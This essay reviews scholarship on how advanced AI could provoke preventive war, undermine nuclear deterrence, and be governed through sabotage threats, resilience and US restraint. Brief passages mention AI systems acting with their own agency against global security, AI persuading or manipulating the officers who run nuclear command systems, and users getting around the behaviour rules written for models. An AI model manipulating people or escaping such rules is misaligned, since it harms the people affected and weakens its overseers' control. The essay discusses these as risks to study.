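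Peace is free in the model, but real states have to pay for deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005) includes such "costs of peace" among the reasons rational states fight. An endless AI arms race could also tempt rivals to start a war, even if their relative power was not changing.

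Finally, Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in office. A takeoff that threatened to put a government's domestic opponents in charge of powerful AI could give that government a similar motive for war, though nobody has modelled that case in detail.

### Rising challengers and declining leaders

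Older theories also trace war to changes in power, but they differ on who attacks. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory, arguing that peace is most secure when one state, satisfied with the existing order, is far stronger than the rest. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the leader's strength, and Organski expected the challenger to start it.

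In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that the states most likely to start major wars are militarily dominant ones that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany in 1914, still strong but afraid of Russia's growth, fits this description. Even if leaders in that position don't want a war, they may take a harder line in a crisis and accept a greater risk that it escalates.

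Fearon's model explains why Copeland's declining state can't simply negotiate. It also helps reconcile two predictions about AI that seem to conflict. If a takeoff put the United States far ahead of China, Organski's power transition theory would predict stability, because no challenger would be close to parity. Fearon's model implies that China would have a motive to attack before the United States got that far ahead. Organski compares the strength of two states at a given moment, while Fearon compares their strength now with their strength later, so a world with one AI superpower might be peaceful even if the shift toward it could cause a war.

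The historical evidence that power shifts cause preventive wars is suggestive but not decisive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but he doubts that preventive motives alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so fear of Russian growth mattered mostly because it made them willing to risk war. The United States knew it was likely to lose its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted until 1949, but did not attack the Soviet Union.

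### Whether states would attack over AI

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

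The framework has four variables, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic: the nature of the expected power shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Fearon's condition covers the first and third. The other two help explain why the risk may be lower than his model suggests. An attack that probably won't work is a poor choice even if its costs are low, and leaders who expect to get on with a stronger rival have less to fear from its rise.

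The bargaining model supports the finding about monopolies, which may seem odd because the state without AGI is the one in danger. If a monopolist's rival has a 10% chance of winning a war now and will soon have a 50% chance, the shift is 40 points, the same as in the earlier example. Yet with δ = 0.9 the monopolist attacks if war would cost it less than 8, rather than 4, because it is much more likely to win now and so has more to gain from fighting while it can. It would also have seen AGI working, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast.

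Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Still, Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Either would be more likely to take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn an AI race into a war that neither side had planned.

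Much of the disagreement is about how large the power shift would be. Delaney puts the chance that a state developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. One reader of his post, who had investigated the question, put it below 10%, because hardly any of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Another reader expected foreign governments to see superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product whose military uses they would notice only gradually. If either reader is right, p₂ is not much higher than p₁ for a long time, and the motive for preventive war is weak.

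But a government acts on the p₂ it expects. Leaders who wrongly believe that a rival's chance of winning is about to jump to 0.9 will be as willing to attack as leaders who are right. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash say an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Slow diffusion through the economy and armed forces would reduce the danger, because a state that was behind would expect to have time to catch up.

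Uncertainty about AGI could make a preventive war more or less likely. A RAND abstract in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), suggests that not knowing what AGI will do might strengthen the pressure to act early. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. That caution would probably weaken as AGI came closer and its power became easier to see.

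Clark concludes that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare, but could also persuade them to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant is a poor alternative, since a government that discovered the danger late would have less time to look for a deal. Burdette and Demelash suggest making an attack less attractive instead, for example by spreading AI development across several protected data centres so that no single strike could stop it.

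## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

How much a government should fear a rival's lead in AI depends on what that AI could do to the government's nuclear weapons. Nine states, including the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. If their nuclear forces could survive an attack planned by a superintelligence, the winner of a race to build one might become far richer than the others but still be unable to conquer them.

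### The claim that superintelligence would be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He predicts that billions of automated scientists will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring "complete dominance", and thinks a few months might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion.

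His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Better sensors and guided weapons can clearly settle a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is poor evidence of what would happen against a state that could destroy cities in retaliation.

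Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also upset the nuclear balance. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure might give a state subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require something like a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide, a way to locate every mobile launcher, or an effective missile shield. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI might make these possible, along with weapons nobody has yet imagined.

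### From wrestling match to auction

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why power shifts can cause preventive wars, rejects the claim about nuclear forces in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues.

The nuclear revolution is the thesis that mutual vulnerability to nuclear retaliation makes conquering a nuclear state infeasible, whatever the balance of other forces. Robert Jervis set it out at length in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The thesis depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Fearon follows Thomas Schelling, who argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons changed world politics mainly by letting a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, rather than by the size of their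 explosions.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now an invasion would be extremely dangerous as long as some of North Korea's nuclear weapons could survive a first strike. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has failed to make the Kim family give up its nuclear programme. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state take over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea could also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles and has a treaty with China, so the example does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons.

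He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

A simple calculation gives the highest risk of nuclear war that a government should accept in order to win. Suppose that winning is worth v, backing down is worth 0, and nuclear war is worth −D. Accepting a risk r makes sense if (1 − r)v is greater than rD, so r must be below v/(v + D). If the harm from nuclear war is nine times the value of winning, the limit is 10%. For a ruler fighting to stay alive, the two may be equal, and the limit is then 50%. The formula does not include military or industrial strength, so a weaker state that cares more about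 winning can be willing to accept more risk than a stronger one.

### Disarming strikes and perfect shields

To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or stop nearly every weapon the rival fired back.

A disarming strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each target. Real failures would often have a common cause, such as a fault in the sensor network, which would make both complete success and the survival of many weapons at once more likely than in this calculation.

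The attacker would have no good way to learn these success rates. Fearon contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system, whose operators can correct mistakes as they go. A first strike happens once, against one particular enemy, and takes thousands of steps that nobody can test under real conditions. AI could produce better simulations, but a government would have to risk its cities on them without knowing whether they were accurate.

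Fearon expects hacking to damage a rival's communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. The target could also disconnect more of its systems from outside networks and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. No computer can deduce a code that is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. Similarly, an AI cannot predict a general's line of attack if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private. These two points are the strongest parts of Fearon's case, because greater intelligence does not supply missing information.

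Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects a defender has to track. If no missile could get through, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country along with illegal drugs, or release underwater drones from merchant ships near its ports. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by looking for other means of delivery, including Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI did make submarines easy to track in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

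Fearon cites the drones that Ukraine hid deep inside Russia and used against Russian airfields in 2025 to show that smuggling works. But the attack also helps Aschenbrenner's case, because it hit long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and the drones reached them in much the way he imagines. Still, destroying some parked bombers is far easier than destroying a whole nuclear arsenal, and the attack did not touch Russia's submarines or land-based missiles.

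Several of the countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city might explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and nobody could redirect a missile that had cut off contact. Deterrence might therefore survive AI, but with a higher risk of accidental nuclear war.

### Why more data may not reveal every weapon

Finding hidden forces would require sensor fusion, or combining data from many sensors into one picture. Fearon relies here on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist of RAND. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) clearly explains the book's argument and its limits.

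Armed forces have often expected computers to show them everything. Insight Turkey's review of the book traces this hope to SAGE, an American air-defence system of the 1950s. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible, within the first quarter of the 21st century, to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, but Russia still did not find Ukraine's drones in time.

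Geist gives two reasons for these disappointments. The first is that sensors can fail and enemies can plant false information, so analysts need a theory about which data to trust, and more data of equally doubtful quality won't give them one. The second is computational complexity, or how quickly the computing a problem requires increases as the problem grows. An extra sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but adds to the work of fitting the data together, and that work can grow faster than the available computing power.

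Suppose three sensors each detect the same ten objects, and a computer must decide which readings belong to which object. There are (10!)² possible ways to match them, or about 13 trillion. With 20 objects there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Good algorithms avoid checking every possibility, but no known algorithm always finds the best match quickly.

Lin, who admires the book, points out that such results apply only to the worst case. Many actual battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. This weakens Geist's claim that theory rules out a disarming strike. But a commander who can tolerate some errors in a conventional battle could not tolerate missing a missile submarine. The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys and changing its routines until the attacker faces something close to the worst case. Lin adds that the defender knows its own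 forces better and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what they are. Geist therefore expects AI to help the hiding side most.

### Arguing about unlimited powers

Fearon also objects to the way people argue about superintelligence, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI could hack a rival's nuclear command system, the rival could disconnect the system, but someone could then suggest that AI might brainwash the officers in charge. Fearon has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if it happened.

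He argues that if AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, no policy can protect anyone, and the only rational course is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, or could do only with great difficulty.

He applies the same approach to a RAND list of threats, which Mitre drew up with his colleague Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee and asked what the government would do if a company announced AI equal to a million of the best programmers.

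| Problem on RAND's list | Fearon's verdict |
|---|---|
| Decisive "wonder weapons" appear suddenly | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack |
| The balance of global power shifts | Too unlikely to justify either response |
| Non-experts can develop weapons of mass destruction | Deserves more attention, and likely to be the bigger physical danger |
| AI systems with their own agency threaten global security | No considered view |
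| Strategic instability increases | Deserves more attention to some extent |

He is more worried about individuals and small groups than about states. A government that releases a deadly germ has to fear retaliation and infection among its own people, but among eight billion people, more than one would try it if AI made it easy. He also expects AI to help people spread distrust, which would make it harder for societies to deal with the other problems.

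Fearon's conclusion about the balance of power leaves room for something like subnuclear dominance. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear state does not consider vital. It might, for instance, help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He does not think this would be very new in military history. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and not all of them have a nuclear ally, so the leader in AI could still dominate much of the world.

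### Dangers short of a disarming strike

AI could make war more likely without giving anyone a reliable first strike. Suppose that, in the auction, AI halves the damage the stronger state expects from nuclear war, from nine times the value of the prize to four and a half times. The highest risk it should accept then rises from 10% to about 18%. Matthew Kroenig argued in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that nuclear superiority gives a state this kind of advantage in a crisis. The failure to coerce North Korea suggests the advantage is often small, but the weaker state may not want to rely on it being small.

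Fearon concedes much of this. If AI made a first strike against existing forces more likely to succeed, he would expect the threatened state to protect its forces better, perhaps through a costly and dangerous arms race. He thinks a planned attack in the meantime is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres as well as nuclear weapons, and that merely appearing able to find a rival's forces could undermine deterrence. A threatened state might then put AI in charge of more military decisions so that it could respond before losing its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the more likely they are to adopt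 AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

### Whether defenders can adapt in time

Fearon's countermeasures help only if states adopt them soon enough. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses submarines to illustrate this problem. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

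Builders began work on the first submarine of that class in 2020 and are due to finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the same programme to argue that states might be unable to modify their forces as fast as AI found weaknesses in them. Some of those weaknesses might be impossible to fix. This seriously challenges Fearon, since past defenders usually had years to respond to a new sensor or weapon.

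But the tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a better sensor is useless against submarines until someone has built enough units and learned to use them. A threatened state can also deploy decoys or change where its submarines patrol without waiting for a new class of submarine. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that could make submarine detection more practical, but no breakthrough had been confirmed when they wrote.

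The danger might also arise before anyone has superintelligence. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good at a few things and ordinary at others. A system that is exceptional only at undersea sensing could threaten a country that keeps most of its nuclear weapons at sea, but a country with several kinds of nuclear forces would have more time to respond.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could remove the near-certainty of retaliation. The size of the lead matters because a state only a few months behind would have almost as much help from AI in hiding its weapons as the leader would have in finding them. Fearon thinks that even a state with no AGI would have many ways to keep its deterrent. This claim is more plausible if the lead is a matter of months than if it equals a century of military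 research.

### What leaders believe

Governments act on the power shifts they expect, so the expectation of an AI breakthrough could start a war even if the breakthrough is impossible. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in the same volume as Fearon and advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. But AI companies oversell it to attract investment, and Mueller thinks the US government has a relatively small voice by comparison.

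Such fears have precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Mueller is fairly optimistic because leaders usually avoid wars that they know to be very risky. He sees no reason for AI to change this unless leaders come to think it has made the world much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues are less reassured, because even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

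Fearon's argument is partly self-fulfilling. If governments accept it, they have less reason to attack a rival that is pulling ahead, and they can spend the time protecting their own forces. Publicly explaining why a disarming strike would probably fail could therefore make the world safer, if the explanation is correct.

### Threats that nobody can yet imagine

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can be sure a nuclear deterrent would hold against a superintelligence. Fearon asks how people can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have described a virus before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They suggest that humans wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like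 gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

The reply works well against anyone who treats the limits of imagination as evidence of safety. It is less effective against Fearon's point about coin tosses and random codes, which concerns information that the AI lacks. The comparison with gorillas also doesn't help a government estimate how likely a disarming strike is, or decide whether to race, negotiate or build decoys.

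Still, Fearon's conclusion is more confident than his reasoning allows. He argues that a reliable first strike is "not likely", then concludes that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". He also makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which he considers fanciful. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 research by Kobi Hackenburg and others in which AI systems out-persuaded human experts. Such persuasion falls far short of controlling the officers who launch missiles, but every nuclear command system includes people, and neither decoys nor better codes would protect them from manipulation.

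Evidence could narrow some of the disagreement. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and they call for large, careful studies. To judge the threat to deterrence, governments would also need to know whether AI improves the detection of submarines faster than it improves ways of hiding them. Few people are well placed to find out. One problem discussed in 80,000 Hours' interview with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who had written about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, was that nuclear specialists do not necessarily keep up with the latest advances in AI.

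## Sabotage, deterrence and reassurance between AI rivals

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence can sabotage the rival's project, or threaten to, rather than go to war or surrender. The leading state can protect its project, threaten to retaliate, or try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from Hendrycks and colleagues. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker would be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, and a state that expected this would not make the bid.

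The sabotage could escalate in steps. Hackers or blackmailed insiders might first spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a rival could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to become "the default regime" as governments realise what is at stake. They also want governments to make it more stable, for instance by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack.

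MAIM can deter a state only if its rivals can detect a dangerous project in time to disable it. The state must also believe that they would do so. And the sabotage must not set off a major war, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching another country's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. The clearest trigger Hendrycks has suggested is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. Developers could quickly switch AI systems from ordinary programming to AI research, and the recursion might be over before a foreign government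 recognised it. A state could also approach the trigger in steps too small to justify an attack.

Progress in 2026 has looked much like that. METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but nobody can identify the day when this became dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection, because a company could remove the last human from its research without anyone outside noticing, while a national blackout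 would be obvious to everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. For now, states can learn this by spying instead, because security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax", according to Hendrycks and Khoja. But this means MAIM works best when security is poor, which also makes models easy to steal. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts this trade-off and advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

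### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against sabotage and supply cuts would take time and money away from research.

Critics doubt that such attacks would stop a determined state. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to the last undamaged version of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the simulation exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development in these exercises, though he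 admits that the sample is small. In 2025, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Delay alone may not deter anyone. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 10. If sabotage only wrecks the project, a state should go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. If failure also brings punishment equal to a loss of 10, the threshold falls to 45%. This is roughly why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats of wider attacks, which are more likely to get out of control.

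Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state that abandons its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even then. Threats against the riskiest methods would push the state towards safer ones, and the cost of protecting itself would slow it down. If it refused inspections and carried on after several attacks, its rivals would also learn more about its intentions. These are sensible arguments for using sabotage to gain time, but they don't show that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

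### Whether the threat is believable and the conflict limited

The threat of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of vague nuclear threats therefore also counts against their argument, because if such threats protect the American power grid, they may also protect American data centres.

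Governments also regard training AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments see the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression, and sabotaging it as self-defence.

The three RAND researchers most feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost paranoidly and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that fear of a power shift can motivate an attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a government that adopts the doctrine has to prepare the attacks, and its rival may not be able to tell whether it is preparing a warning attack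 or a war.

Delaney has put numbers on the argument. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely overall even if each step is more likely than not.

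### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Both forms of deterrence depend on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, and neither requires trust. The table shows the main differences, most of which Wildeford and Delaney point out.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous |
| What the other side can see | Missiles on their way | Data centres, but not necessarily what the AI can do |
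| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How well the response works | Almost certainly devastating | Uncertain, and perhaps only a delay |
| What a state risks by waiting | Little, if its weapons can survive a first strike | Losing its chance to act |

The last and most serious difference is that a secure second strike lets a government wait until it is sure that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a government that waits for certainty may find that its rival's AI can already block the sabotage. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

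Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with MAD was meant mainly to help explain the idea, and that attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel. Those attacks show that states will sabotage a programme they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attacks are weak evidence of what China and the United States would dare to do to each other.

### Three ways to prevent an attack

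Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues looks at the problem from the side of a state that might suffer a preventive attack, and groups that state's options into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept incoming weapons, hide or harden its facilities, and keep spares, including in allied countries. The state has to pay most of the cost in advance, and attackers can still attack whatever it left unprotected. Denial also works poorly when attacks are cheap, because a hacker who can try again for almost no money has little reason to stop, even if each attempt will probably fail.

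Punishment deters an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker gains. This may be the cheaper option for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. But a threat to do equal damage to the attacker's AI programme may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might willingly sacrifice its own programme to ruin the leader's. The leader then has to threaten something worse, and the rival may not believe the threat.

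The leader also has to know whom to punish. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur might corrupt a training run and leave its victim unsure who did it. Mueller suggests that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage, which would partly offset the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. However, they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a government can't act on that warning if it mistakes the attack for a software fault or blames the wrong country.

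Reassurance makes peace look better than attacking. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that lacked it, and whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The leader in AI could reassure rivals by sharing technology, letting them see more of its work, or deliberately leaving its facilities vulnerable. These measures work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well. China may need less reassurance than Americans assume, because its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the research and put it to better use.

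A state can't fully protect its data centres while also leaving them exposed to reassure rivals, and preparations to retaliate can look like preparations to attack. Mueller sees more promise in measures that serve one purpose without undermining the others. Backup facilities, for example, don't threaten anyone, and better ways to trace cyberattacks have no obvious drawback.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

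Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, or "trample" them. They focus on the government even though companies build the AI, partly because foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

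A promise of this kind faces the commitment problem. American intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the old ones found their new power tempting.

Patell and Guest model a leading state that may be restrained or aggressive, facing a rival that can't tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains V from trampling the rival and loses m from breaking its promise of restraint, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V. The damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a state that dominated them.

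Spending money in advance to prove good intentions works even less well. An aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the same amount, wait, and then overpower its rival. A cost changes the leader's choice only if keeping its word lets the leader avoid the cost or recover the money.

One way to arrange this is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. But a loss that looks enormous now might seem trivial after a takeoff. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

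In 1987, Eric Drexler discussed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would make a first strike impossible instead of deterring it. Other countries would have to verify the restrictions and confirm that the United States had no large arsenal of unrestricted weapons. Both sides would also have reasons to fool the sensors. A weapon that shuts itself down over foreign territory would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location.

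Patell and Guest also consider an automatic switch that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous. They regard all three mechanisms as speculative and far outside normal security policy.

Their nearer-term measures are weaker, but the government could combine them. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over the use of force, and have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. However, a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over sooner. Rules for the models would be hard to enforce, because users often get around such restrictions. A full guarantee would also have to bind every later model the AI helped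 build, which could prevent people from correcting its mistakes.

None of these nearer-term measures would satisfy a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Most governments will be less certain, so restraint will be easier to demonstrate. If a country thinks being trampled would be twice as bad as a preventive war, it should attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 50%. If it is 90% sure that a decisive advantage is possible, 90% sure that the United States will get one and 90% sure that the United States would use it, the combined chance is 73%. Reducing the last figure to 60% lowers the combined chance to 49%, just enough to prevent the attack. If the first two figures are only 70%, the combined chance cannot exceed 49%, so the country has no reason to attack however aggressive it thinks the United States is.

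The measures might not have to be permanent, since a rival may expect to catch up. But they could backfire, because special rules for weapons developed with AI might convince other countries that such weapons are coming.

### Resilience as an alternative to sabotage

Mazarr combines restraint with denial in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and its AI infrastructure much harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

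MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, while Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and probably more slowly than some advocates think. In that case, neither side would face a single moment when it had to act or be defeated.

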